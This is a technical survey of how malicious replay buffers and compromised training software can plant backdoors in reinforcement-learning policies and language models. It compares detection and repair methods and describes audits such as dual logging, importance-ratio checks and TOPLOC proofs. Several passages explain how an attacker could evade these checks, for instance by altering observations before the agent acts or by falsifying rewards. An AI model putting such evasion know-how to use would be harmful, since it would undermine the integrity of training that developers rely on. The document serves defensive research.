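Other projects are easier to check because they contain less code. CleanRL puts each algorithm in a single file, and its PPO program stores experience in a few arrays beside the training loop. An attacker would have to edit a file the user is likely to read to replace that rollout buffer with a malicious one. This protection doesn't cover all of CleanRL, since its DQN program for years imported its replay buffer from Stable-Baselines3.

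Large laboratories often write their own training software, so an attacker who published a malicious buffer might never reach them. The attacker would need an insider, stolen credentials or a compromised dependency. But laboratories also publish some of this software, such as slime, and a malicious change to it could affect many outside developers.

The incidents above also suggest why an attacker might not bother to corrupt a buffer. Stolen passwords and computing power are useful immediately, while a backdoored policy is useful only if the victim finishes training it and deploys it somewhere the attacker can show it the trigger. This probably limits the threat to patient attackers with a specific target, such as whoever was behind the XZ backdoor.

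No buffer attack is known, which is some evidence that such attacks are rare. A lack of known cases would be stronger evidence that theft or cryptocurrency mining was rare, because those leave missing funds, unfamiliar network traffic or busy processors. After a successful buffer attack, an investigator might take the agent's failure for an ordinary mistake.

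## Can the backdoor be found or removed after training?

Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor that exists only in a policy's weights, because the new run starts with fresh weights. But it doesn't help if a malicious buffer stays in place, as Vyas and colleagues argue for TrojanentRL.

The argument is easier to check with the inputs to training written out:

$$\theta = T(\theta_0, E, C)$$

Retraining from scratch probably won't remove the backdoor, because it changes only the starting weights. The environment and the training components, including the malicious buffer, stay the same. The buffer acts on observations, actions and rewards, whose format doesn't depend on the starting weights, so a second run should go much like the first. The same reasoning applies if the developer changes the network's layers. This conclusion follows from how the attack is set up, and nobody has tested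 it.

If a developer retrains from scratch with an independent buffer, $C$ changes too and the argument no longer holds. The new buffer has to come from a different source, because a fresh download from a compromised one would contain the same malicious code. The developer also has to discard any saved experience that passed through the old buffer.

Continuing to train the old weights with a clean buffer is less reliable. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what they call "direct retraining", presumably starting from the backdoored weights, since a new network would have no backdoor to keep. In Breakout, the trigger cut the agent's return from 445 to 33, and further training raised the return with the trigger to 309. In Pong, further training raised the return with the trigger only from 2.1 to 3.0, and the return without the trigger fell from 16.9 to 7.1.

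Retraining from scratch can also be too expensive, or impossible for someone who downloaded a finished policy. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find or suppress a backdoor in the policy itself.

### Recovering the trigger

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, start from the attacker's false rewards. If training rewarded the target action whenever the trigger was present, the agent's value network should give triggered states a high value. BIRD therefore searches for a change $\Delta$ to the observation that raises the value the agent expects:

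$$\max_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\,Q(s+\Delta, a)\right]$$

Many changes might raise this value a little, so the search also favours small, dense patches, which most attackers use, and the patch it finds is a guess at the trigger.

BIRD then adds the recovered pattern to every observation and measures the agent's real reward:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{return with } \Delta - \text{return without } \Delta}{\text{largest possible difference in return}}$$

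A clean agent's return should stay about the same or rise, because its value network learned from true rewards, while a backdoored agent's return should collapse. Chen, Guo and colleagues treat the policy as backdoored if $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower, a strict threshold meant to avoid false alarms.

That threshold could miss a backdoor that does only moderate damage. In Breakout, the trigger reduced the return of TrojanentRL's agent by 41%, so $\phi$ might be only about −0.4 even if BIRD recovered the trigger perfectly. Chen, Guo and colleagues assume that the agents are well trained and say that weaker agents need a different threshold.

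To remove the backdoor, BIRD trains the policy further with the recovered trigger and the true rewards. Chen, Guo and colleagues found that this alone often left the agent vulnerable to the real trigger, because the recovered one differed slightly. BIRD therefore also resets some of the neurons involved, on the theory that the two triggers activate many of the same ones.

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) finds the trigger by explaining the policy's decisions, then retrains the policy to remove the trigger's influence. The paper proves that this retraining improves a backdoored agent's performance when the trigger is present and changes its performance without the trigger by at most a bounded amount.

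Other researchers have had mixed results with SHINE. It did very well in Yu and colleagues' tests, but Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Plan2Cleanse* that they could not reproduce its published performance on Atari games, even after using the official code and corresponding with SHINE's first author.

Both methods continue training the policy, so the defender needs an independent buffer to keep the malicious one from corrupting the repair. BIRD's detection test doesn't have this problem, because it leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

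### Filtering observations and watching neurons

In 2022, Bharti, Zhang, Singla and Zhu proposed a defence that leaves the policy alone and cleans its observations instead. The defender collects observations from a clean environment and finds the directions in which they vary most. These directions, $u_1$ to $u_d$, span what *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) calls the safe subspace. The defender then projects each new observation onto it:

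$$\text{Proj}_E(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^{\top} s$$

Suppose a robot has two sensors that always agree in normal use, so its observations look like (3, 3) or (5, 5). The safe subspace is the line where both readings are equal. If a trigger changes (3, 3) to (2, 4), the projection changes it back to (3, 3), so the policy never receives the trigger. But if the trigger changes (3, 3) to (5, 5), the projection does not remove it, because (5, 5) is a normal observation.

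The defence therefore depends on the trigger lying outside the safe subspace. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the idea to programs that control mobile networks, makes the same assumption. It uses 2,048 clean observations by default, but recovery stayed at 100% with only 8. Eight observations can span at most eight directions, so the normal observations in that task probably vary in only a few ways. The defence is likely to need many more observations for an Atari game.

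Projection can also remove details that the policy needs. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it cut the agent's ordinary return in Breakout from 445 to 212. In Chen, Chin and colleagues' tests, which scored the game differently, the return fell only from 22.9 to 21.5. The loss may depend on how many clean observations the defender collects and how many directions they keep, but the studies don't isolate the cause.

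In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tried to detect triggers that look like normal observations. Such a trigger may pass through a filter, but the policy's neurons still have to respond to it. Their method monitors the neurons for unusual patterns of activity while the agent runs. It needs access to the network's internals and clean data for comparison, and it raises an alarm without correcting the agent's action.

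### BehaviorGuard

Three methods from 2026 pay more attention to what the agent does than to what the trigger looks like. BehaviorGuard monitors the probabilities the policy gives to each action. The defender first records the average probability $\mu_k$ of each action $k$ during clean runs, and its standard deviation $\sigma_k$. At each later step, BehaviorGuard computes a drift score from the current probabilities $p_{t,k}$:

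$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Suppose an agent has two actions with average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The score is 1 if the policy gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and 9 if it gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

BehaviorGuard judges a whole run by combining its average score with the share of steps that have very unusual scores. It flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so it would also flag about one clean run in twenty.

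If the drift score stays high for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing the agent's action half the time. It substitutes the action that was most common at that time step in the clean runs, regardless of the current observation. This might work in an Atari game that unfolds in much the same way each time, but it could be a poor choice for a robot in a changing environment.

Yu and colleagues tested the method against TrojDRL on Atari games. The table shows average returns in two of them:

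| Defence | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Space Invaders, no trigger | Space Invaders, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 722 | 114 |
| Further training | 435 | 309 | 762 | 752 |
| Subspace projection | 212 | 221 | 282 | 429 |
| BIRD | 478 | 404 | 626 | 653 |
| SHINE | 506 | 571 | 880 | 952 |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 775 | 783 |

SHINE scored higher than BehaviorGuard in both games, though the spread within each result is large. BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes for calibration and 1,000 episodes of play, compared with 6.75 hours for SHINE and 1.3 hours for BIRD.

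BehaviorGuard also did better against an attack, based on the inception attacks, that keeps false rewards within limits. Yu and colleagues measured the share of lost performance each defence restored, where 1 is a full recovery. BehaviorGuard scored 1.09, SHINE 0.72 and BIRD 0.64. BIRD's low score fits its reliance on unusually high values, which an attacker with limited rewards may not produce.

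BehaviorGuard needs a trustworthy baseline, which may be hard to get after a buffer attack. Yu and colleagues say that backdoored policies drift even when no trigger is present, and they show this by comparing backdoored policies with clean ones. A developer who trained every agent with the same malicious buffer has no clean policy for this comparison. They could still record the suspect agent in a trigger-free environment and look for sudden changes later, but that baseline would already include any constant drift.

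Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may need recalibrating when conditions change. They have not tested attackers who deliberately keep the drift small.

### PolicyGuard

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) assumes that the defender can see only the agent's observations and actions. The defender runs the agent for 20,000 episodes in a clean environment and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each of its predictions. Uncertainty is higher for steps that differ from those the model has already processed, so high uncertainty suggests that the agent is behaving in an unfamiliar way.

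In the simplest case, with one reference step $z$ and no noise, the uncertainty about a new step $x$ is

$$U(x) = 1 - k(x, z)^2$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of the two steps from 0 to 1. A similarity of 0.95 gives an uncertainty of about 0.10, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.96.

The full model processes complete episodes, but a defender who wants to stop a bad action can't wait for the episode to end. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of earlier clean episodes. It calculates the uncertainty for each combination and averages the middle half of the results.

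Guo and Huang measured how often a randomly chosen backdoored step received a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 0.5. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 on three Atari games attacked with TrojDRL, and 0.859 on four two-player games where the opponent's moves were the trigger. SHINE averaged 0.819 on the Atari games and 0.796 on the two-player games. An older method called STRIP reached 0.900 on the Atari games, but it needs the policy's action probabilities.

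Another test used a backdoor written as an ordinary "if" statement, which switches to a second, malicious policy when the trigger appears. STRIP's score fell to 0.482, about the same as guessing, while PolicyGuard's rose slightly to 0.868. PolicyGuard doesn't depend on how the agent produces its actions, so it can work even when the backdoor isn't in the network's weights.

These scores could still mean many false alarms in practice. Against Q-Incept in Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75% of backdoored steps and wrongly flagged 10% of normal ones. Guo and Huang tested it on equal numbers of each. If instead only 1% of 10,000 steps were backdoored, PolicyGuard would catch about 75 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 7% of its alarms would be correct, so a system that stopped the agent at every alarm would be hard to use.

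Guo and Huang also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it and made the malicious actions look more like normal ones. In two two-player games, the agent did not learn the backdoor unless the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the data, and at those rates the agent's ordinary performance fell sharply.

### Plan2Cleanse

Plan2Cleanse looks for the trigger by trying possible ones in a simulator. In a two-player game, these are sequences of opponent moves, and the method scores each one by how badly the agent does afterward. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to spend more time on the sequences that do the most damage. The defender needs a simulator and a reward signal, but no clean data or access to the agent's weights.

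Chen, Chin and colleagues repeated the search from 500 random starting points, allowing up to 1,000 episodes for each. In a game between simulated humanoid robots, it found a working trigger 99.7% of the time, compared with 60.9% for PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains an opponent to find triggers. With four-legged robots, it succeeded 94.6% of the time, but the trigger was fairly easy to find, since random search succeeded 58.6% of the time. Their search found no triggers in clean agents.

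When the agent later meets a move close to a known trigger, Plan2Cleanse simulates several possible responses and picks the best. In the humanoid game, this raised the backdoored agent's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the clean agent's 47.0%. With the four-legged robots, the win rate reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse.

For Atari games, the method searches for areas of the screen where a patch changes the agent's action. With the trigger present, it raised the average return in Breakout from 16.3 to 20.5, compared with 22.9 without a trigger. But planning each replacement action took a lot of simulation, about 600 steps in Breakout and 2,000 in the robot games. The search can also miss a rare trigger, so finding nothing doesn't prove that a policy is clean.

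### What the defences need

| Defence | What the defender must have | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | The policy's weights, its value network and a clean environment | Yes |
| SHINE | The policy's weights and episodes in which the trigger may appear | Yes |
| Subspace projection | Clean observations | No |
| Activation monitoring | The policy's weights and clean data | No |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities and records of clean runs | No |
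| PolicyGuard | Observations and actions from 20,000 clean episodes | No |
| Plan2Cleanse | A simulator and a reward signal | No |

A developer who suspects that the buffer was corrupted can probably meet these requirements. The attacker altered only the stored records, so the developer can still collect clean observations from the environment, as long as they record them without the suspect buffer. PPO also trains a value network, so a developer who used PPO should already have the one BIRD needs.

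There are no published results for any of these defences against a buffer attack. BIRD, SHINE and the activation study came out before TrojanentRL. Yu and colleagues tested other attacks, as did Guo and Huang. Chen, Chin and colleagues describe TrojanentRL in their review of earlier work, but their main experiments don't include it.

This gap may matter less than it seems, because a buffer attack leaves an ordinary backdoor in the weights. TrojanentRL's backdoor had much the same effect as TrojDRL's, which several of these defences can suppress. The white patch in the corner is the kind of trigger that BIRD and Plan2Cleanse are designed to find. However, researchers have designed attacks that defeat particular defences, so passing one test is limited evidence that a policy is safe.

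### Training that tolerates corrupted data

Another approach is to accept that some data may be corrupt and limit the harm it does during training. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves how well this can work. Its attacker knows the task and the learning algorithm, watches every step, and can replace any reward or next state. The only limit is that the attacker can interfere in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes.

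They first prove that no algorithm can fully overcome such an attacker. For any algorithm, there is some task in which, with a probability of at least one quarter, it fails to find a policy within

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

of the best possible return. The proof uses two tasks that the attacker can make look alike. For example, suppose each episode is a single choice between two buttons. Button A pays 1 half the time. Button B pays 1 either 51% or 49% of the time, depending on the task. By changing a payment of 1 to 0 in 2% of episodes, the attacker can make the better version of B look like the worse one. The learner can't tell which task it faces, however much data it collects, so in one of them it will lose about 0.01 per episode. That is half of $\varepsilon$.

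Zhang and colleagues then study natural policy gradient, a method related to PPO. If the attacker's rewards stay between 0 and 1, the lost return grows no faster than the square root of $\varepsilon$. Leaving out a term for the accuracy the user asks for, the bound is

$$V^{*} - V^{\hat{\pi}} \ \leq\ \tilde{O}\left(W\sqrt{\frac{|A|\,\kappa\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^{3}}}\right)$$

$V^{*}$ is the best possible return and $V^{\hat{\pi}}$ is the trained policy's return, both in the clean environment. $|A|$ is the number of actions, $W$ bounds the size of the weights in the value function, and $\kappa$ measures how well the starting states used in training cover those the best policy visits. $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that action values are a linear function of known features, which is not true of a typical neural network.

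The bound is more useful for showing how the loss grows than for predicting its size. Even with $W$, $|A|$ and $\kappa$ all set to 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the bound is 100, which is the most an agent could earn if each reward were at most 1.

Without a limit on the rewards, a single huge false value could ruin an update, so Zhang and colleagues add a filter. Each update fits a line to the observed returns. The filter removes the most extreme of the records that would pull this line unusually hard in one direction, then refits the line, and repeats this until the remaining records agree well enough. With this filter, the loss grows no faster than $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, whatever rewards the attacker uses. This is a weaker guarantee than the square-root bound for an attacker whose rewards are limited. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01 and its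 fourth root is 0.1.

In tests on six simulated robots, the attacker corrupted 1% of episodes by reversing the rewards and multiplying them by up to 64. An ordinary algorithm failed completely, while a neural-network version of the filtered algorithm did about as well as it would have without an attack. In a demonstration with rewards multiplied by 100, a robot trained with the ordinary algorithm learned to run backwards.

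### Why these guarantees don't rule out a backdoor

These bounds all limit how much return the policy loses in the clean environment. The trigger never appears there, so the policy's response to it doesn't affect the return. A policy could satisfy the bounds and still take the target action every time the trigger appeared.

These methods protect clean return, which a backdoor attacker also tries to preserve. In the two-action task from earlier, the best policy takes the honest action in Start and earns 9. A backdoored policy that takes the honest action in the ordinary Start state, and the target action only when the trigger is present, also earns 9 in the clean environment. It loses no return compared with the best policy, so even a guarantee with zero error would allow it.

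The share of data an attacker alters also depends on whether it is measured in steps or episodes. Kiourti and colleagues altered 0.025% of steps. If an attacker spread that many changes at random over episodes of 1,000 steps, about 22% of episodes would contain at least one. That is far above the 1% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, although an attacker could concentrate the changes in fewer episodes.

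The filter might still remove some poisoned records, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on backdoors. In their hardest task, it caught more of the false data as the false rewards grew larger. So it would probably be more useful against SleeperNets, which can store large rewards, than against Q-Incept, which keeps every reward within the normal range.

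## How can buffer code and stored experience be checked?

The most dependable check is to log each transition twice, once as it leaves the environment and once as it reaches the learner, and compare the two logs. This catches any change made in between, whether by malicious buffer code or by someone tampering with the records. Other checks take less work but catch fewer attacks. Nobody seems to have tested any of these checks against a buffer built to plant a backdoor.

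### Checking where the code came from

Vyas and colleagues end their study by calling for "supply-chain integrity verification", better records of where models come from, and monitoring of agents while they run. They don't describe checks specific to buffers, but several ordinary software security checks apply to them.

A developer can start by pinning dependencies, which means listing the exact version of every package and a hash of its file. A hash is a short number computed from the file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Python's standard installer can reject any package whose hash isn't on the list, which would have kept out the fake torchtriton package. Pinning doesn't help if the listed version was already malicious.

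A digital signature shows who released a package, but that person may not be trustworthy. The XZ backdoor, for example, came from a contributor who was authorized to publish releases.

Build provenance is a signed record of the source code and build service that produced a package. SLSA, the framework behind Vyas and colleagues' five stages, defines levels of assurance for these records. A developer can use the record to confirm that the installed buffer came from the public source code. This would have exposed part of the XZ attack, because a script that activated the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public repository. Provenance doesn't show that the source code is safe, so someone still has to read it.

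The developer's own files need the same treatment, including any custom functions that a training program such as slime loads.

### Testing the buffer with known transitions

A rollout buffer should return the observations, actions, rewards and log-probabilities it received, and it may also compute advantages from the rewards, value estimates and episode flags. A tester can check this by passing made-up transitions through the buffer. The returned fields should match the inputs exactly, and the advantages should match a separate calculation apart from rounding.

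The images should have no effect on the other fields. The tester can therefore repeat the test with the same rewards and values but different observations, such as blank screens, white patches in each corner, checkerboards and odd combinations of sensor readings. If a reward or an advantage changes, the buffer's code must depend on the image, which an ordinary rollout buffer has no reason to do. (Some replay buffers, such as those for hindsight experience replay, do rewrite rewards, so the tester would have to compare them with their documented rules.)

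This test should work well against a buffer that adds the trigger itself, as TrojanentRL's probably does. If the buffer alters 0.025% of records at random, about 250 out of a million made-up transitions would come back altered. The tester knows what went in, so an automatic comparison would find them all.

The test is much weaker against code that responds only to a trigger already in the observation. A 3-by-3 patch can go in 6,724 positions in an 84-by-84 frame. If every pixel in the patch is black or white, there are 512 possible patterns and about 3.4 million combinations of pattern and position, which a computer could try in full. If each pixel can be any of 256 shades, there are about $3 \times 10^{25}$ combinations. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would almost certainly never try it, so the buffer would pass the test.

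Malicious code could also work correctly during a short test and start altering records only later in a long training run. Comparing real training data avoids both problems because the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger or when the attack begins.

### Comparing two logs

For each step, one log records what the environment produced and what the agent did, and the other records what the learner received. The logs can store a hash of each frame instead of the whole frame. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so one hash per step for a run of 80 million steps would fill about 2.6 gigabytes, compared with about 560 gigabytes for the frames.

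If an attacker adds any trigger to a stored observation, the observation's hash changes, so the auditor doesn't need to spot anything suspicious in the image. However, the check has to allow for legitimate changes, such as the value estimate that Stable-Baselines3 adds to the reward when an episode runs out of time. The simplest way is to apply the same documented change to the first log before comparing the two logs.

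The logs also have to be protected from the attacker, since a malicious buffer in the same program could rewrite both or disable the comparison. A separate program, preferably on another machine, should therefore write the environment's log. The second log is harder to protect because the buffer and the learner usually run in the same program. A developer could separate them too, but training would be somewhat slower.

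Comparing the two logs would not reveal changes made before the first log. In Daze, the malicious simulator supplies the altered observations, so the logs would agree. They would also agree if a malicious wrapper altered the observations before they were first logged.

An attacker might edit the logs afterwards to hide the difference. To make such edits detectable, the logging program can publish a commitment, such as a hash of the log so far, after every batch. An edited log would no longer match the published commitments. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a design that extends this idea to all of training, with commitments to the model's weights, the optimiser's state and the data. The data commitment combines a secure hash with a rolling hash, which is quick to update as data arrives, so that a verifier can later check any fragment of the training data.

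A commitment shows only that the data hasn't changed since the commitment was made. If a malicious buffer alters a record before then, the commitment will be to the altered version.

### Checking whether the records fit together

Without a log from the environment, an auditor can still look for records that couldn't be genuine. Rathbun and colleagues describe a simple detector that flags any reward outside the range the task can give. It raises no false alarms if the range is correct, and it catches TrojDRL and SleeperNets whenever they store rewards outside it.

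Reward limits should be set for each task. Many programs clip rewards in every Atari game to between −1 and 1, but Breakout never gives a negative reward. A limit set for Breakout would therefore catch TrojDRL's penalty of −1, which the general limit allows. Neither limit would stop Q-Incept. Rathbun and colleagues found its rewards in Q\*bert "indistinguishable" from natural ones.

An auditor can also add up the stored rewards for an episode and compare the total with the score the environment reported, after applying any clipping. This works best if the attacker changed one reward and nothing else. SleeperNets and Q-Incept also adjust the reward before it. Suppose two consecutive rewards are 1 and 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. The attacker raises the second reward to 1 and lowers the first by 0.99:

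| | Stored rewards | Plain total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 1 | $1 + 0.99 \times 0 = 1$ |
| Altered | 0.01, 1 | 1.01 | $0.01 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1$ |

The discounted total is unchanged, so an auditor who recomputed only discounted returns would miss the tampering. The undiscounted total differs by 0.01, but in a game that gives only whole-number rewards, the stored reward of 0.01 is a much clearer sign of tampering.

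The auditor should recompute the advantages too. A malicious buffer could leave every reward alone and change the advantages, which PPO uses directly.

Atari observations can also be checked against each other. Each contains the four latest frames, so each frame appears in four consecutive observations. If an attacker adds a patch to the newest frame of a single stored observation, the next three observations still contain the clean version. The attacker could alter all four copies, but this would put the patch in observations they hadn't meant to poison.

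### The importance ratio

An auditor can also recompute the action probabilities that PPO stores. The program usually fills the buffer before it computes the importance ratio (each action's current probability divided by its stored one), as described in the documentation of ObjectRL, a reinforcement-learning library. The weights haven't changed by then, so every ratio should be 1.

Suppose the agent takes an action with a probability of 0.60. After the episode, an attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation. The auditor puts this altered observation through the unchanged policy, which now gives the action a probability of 0.45:

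$$\rho = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75$$

One policy can't give two different probabilities for the same action and observation, so the recorded observation, action or probability has changed, but the ratio doesn't show which.

The auditor has to check the whole buffer before the first update. In PPO's Atari setup, the first minibatch contains only 256 of the 1,024 records. By the second minibatch the weights have already changed, so a ratio of 0.75 might be normal.

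The check should become more sensitive as the backdoor develops. Early in training, the network may barely respond to a nine-pixel patch, and the ratio for a triggered record might be 1.001. If the policy later learns to take the target action 99% of the time when the trigger is present, any other action has a probability of at most 0.01. For a non-target action that the agent originally took with probability 0.60, the ratio is then below 0.02.

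An attacker can avoid the check by changing the observation before the agent acts. The agent then chooses its action from the altered observation, so the stored probability is correct for the altered record. Inner-loop attacks such as TrojDRL work this way. TrojanentRL would too if, as Vyas and colleagues say, its buffer alters observations before they reach the policy.

An attacker who changed only the rewards would leave every ratio at 1, because neither probability in the ratio depends on the reward.

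Malicious buffer code with access to the policy could also recalculate the probability by running the altered observation through the policy, then store the result. An attacker who can only edit records would find this harder because they would need a copy of the policy's current weights.

Some training programs themselves remove the check. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that ignores the probabilities from the machines that generated the text. The trainer calculates its own at the start of each round of updates, because those from the generation software weren't numerically stable. Both probabilities in the ratio then come from the same weights and the same record, so the ratio starts at 1 even if the record is false.

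### Allowing for numerical noise

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. The effect on the ratio is usually tiny for a small policy on one machine, but it can be much larger for a language model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same prompt through one model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the most likely token.

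Developers can reduce this noise. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, have adopted a method that makes their output repeatable. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such methods give identical results only when the hardware and software stay the same.

Otherwise the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which concerns companies that run models for customers, argues that rounding errors from an honest run should follow a stable, predictable distribution, and that a substituted model should produce noticeably larger errors. An auditor could measure the range of the ratios in a trusted run and flag values outside it, though a small enough change by an attacker would still pass.

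### Why spot checks are weak

Checking a random sample of records is cheaper than checking them all. If an attacker alters a share $p$ of the records, the sample size $n$ that gives a 95% chance of including at least one of them is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The sample grows quickly as attacks become more selective:

| Share of records altered | Example | Sample for a 95% chance of including one |
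|---|---|---|
| 25% | Malicious node in decentralised training | 11 |
| 10% | BAFFLE | 29 |
| 5% | CS-GBA | 59 |
| 0.025% | TrojDRL and TrojanentRL in most games | About 12,000 |
| 0.0006% | SleeperNets in the trading task | About 500,000 |

Reading 12,000 records at ten seconds each would take 33 hours, and only about three of them would be altered. If the auditor wrongly suspected 1% of the honest records, there would also be roughly 120 false alarms. An auditor who recognised only half of the altered records would need to read about 24,000 to find as many.

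An auditor with two independent logs can have a computer compare every record, so there is little reason to check only a sample. Sampling makes more sense when each check takes a lot of compute, such as rerunning a large language model.

The attacker mustn't know which records the auditor will choose. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking the output of language models run on other people's computers, first has each computer publish a hash that commits it to its results. The system then combines all the hashes into a random seed that determines which positions to check, so a computer can't change its results after learning which positions were chosen.

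*OVIG* (2026) uses a similar order for training. The company doing the training commits to its evidence before a random draw decides which intervals a committee will verify. The design assumes that most committee members are honest and that everyone involved is trying to maximize profit. The second assumption suits a company that might cut corners to save computing time, but it may not suit an attacker willing to lose a deposit to plant a backdoor.

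Malicious buffer code could return clean data when an auditor asks for a sample, but send altered data to the learner. The auditor therefore has to take the sample from the data the learner actually receives.

### How INTELLECT-2 checked records from strangers

The most complete published example of checking experience before training on it comes from INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter language model. Prime Intellect, which builds software for decentralised training, trained it on maths and programming problems. Anyone could join and generate completions on their own computers, which together did several times as much computing as the company's training machines. The company couldn't trust these contributors, so it checked their completions before training on them.

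Each round worked as follows:

1. The trainer sent its latest weights to the contributors, which took 14 minutes on average. Each contributor's computer compared a hash of the weights with the official one.
2. The contributor's computer generated completions, along with a proof of the calculation, and uploaded them in a file.
3. Trusted machines called validators checked the files.
4. The trainer used the files that passed. If a file failed, the contributor lost their place in the project and faced a financial penalty.

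The validators used the proof, made with a method called TOPLOC, to confirm that the contributor had run the right model. They also checked that the contributor had not cut completions short to save computing time. Each completion had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.

Another check used the probabilities that the large model assigns to the tokens in each completion. Most are close to 1 when the model generated the text itself. If a contributor used a smaller, cheaper model instead, some tokens would have very low probabilities, forming a second cluster near 0.

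Contributors couldn't choose easy problems either. The program selected the problems using a random seed calculated from the contributor's address, the training step and the number of files already submitted, and a validator could repeat the calculation. Finally, the validators checked the file format and whether values such as rewards and advantages were within set limits.

Verification added little overhead. Generating the proofs slowed the contributors' computers by about 1%. Validation usually took less than a minute, partly because the validators checked only a random sample of the data. In the run with shorter answers, the trainer had enough verified completions about 22 minutes after sending out the weights.

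### What a TOPLOC proof contains

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) bases the proof on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. A different model would produce different activations, so they can serve as a fingerprint. An ordinary hash of them wouldn't work because the slightest rounding difference would change it completely.

TOPLOC takes the final layer's activations once every 32 tokens and keeps only the 128 largest, because rounding affects large activations less than small ones. It then stores the positions and values of those 128 together as a polynomial.

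For example, suppose the two largest activations are at positions 3 and 5, with values 2 and 8. The line $P(x) = 3x - 7$ passes through both points, so the proof needs to contain only the coefficients, 3 and −7. A validator who runs the same model finds large activations at positions 3 and 5, calculates $P(3) = 2$ and $P(5) = 8$, and compares these with the observed values. A different model might have its largest activations at positions 4 and 9, where the line gives 5 and 20, which probably won't match that model's activations.

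The real proof uses 128 points and whole-number arithmetic, and takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. Storing all the activations would take about a thousand times as much space.

To check a proof, the validator runs the prompt and the finished completion through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the completion with a separate pass for each token. The validator then compares the 128 values. In the usual number format, the proof fails if more than 38 values differ in their exponent, which sets a number's approximate size. It also fails if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

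Ong and colleagues chose these limits by measuring honest differences:

| What changed between generation and checking | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of graphics processors | At most 20 |
| Software for the attention layers | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC classified all the honest and dishonest cases correctly, and the two groups were far apart. Cryptographic proofs can offer stronger guarantees, but they are currently far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such method would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer and another 18 days to check it.

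Ong and colleagues say that the margin for detection is narrow when a contributor uses 8-bit numbers to save memory, and that slight changes to a model's weights are significantly harder to catch. This could matter in reinforcement learning, where each update changes the model very little. A contributor might pass the check with slightly old weights, which would probably do no harm, but a lightly modified model might also pass and could be harmful.

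### What the proof leaves open

A TOPLOC proof shows that a particular text produces particular activations in a particular model, but not that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a dishonest contributor could write anything, run it through the correct model, and submit a perfect proof. They say such a proof establishes "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

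The planted phrase from the decentralised training experiments could therefore pass. INTELLECT-2's check on token probabilities might detect it, but that check tests for a cluster of unlikely tokens, and five words in an answer of several thousand tokens might not stand out. A stricter rule, which stopped this phrase in those experiments, is to reject any completion with a token outside the model's top 50.

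Contributors to INTELLECT-2 may also have been able to falsify rewards. Their computers ran the programs that the model wrote, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe a limit on the reported rewards but don't mention recalculating them. The reward was 1 for solving a problem and 0 for failing, so a contributor could report 1 for a wrong answer and stay within any sensible limit.

The range must also have been fairly wide, because the model lost 0.0003 points for each token by which it missed a target length. An answer 10,000 tokens too long would lose 3 points.

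One false reward could have a large effect. Suppose all 16 completions of a problem are wrong and, ignoring length, earn 0. The program would normally discard the group, since it contains nothing to learn from. If a contributor changes one reward to 1, the program keeps the group and gives that completion an advantage of 3.87. For maths problems, the trainer could detect the false reward by checking the final answers itself, which takes little computing time. For programming problems, it would have to run the code again in a protected environment.

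Someone might also change a file after the validators accept it. The trainer could guard against this by saving a hash of each accepted file and checking the file against that hash when loading the data.

### The grail proof

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a similar check for grail, the decentralised system that reuses verified completions. The proof takes the 32 largest activations for each token, rounds them on a logarithmic scale, and compresses them into 4 bytes. Validators recompute the activations and compare them, with tolerances that allow for different hardware.

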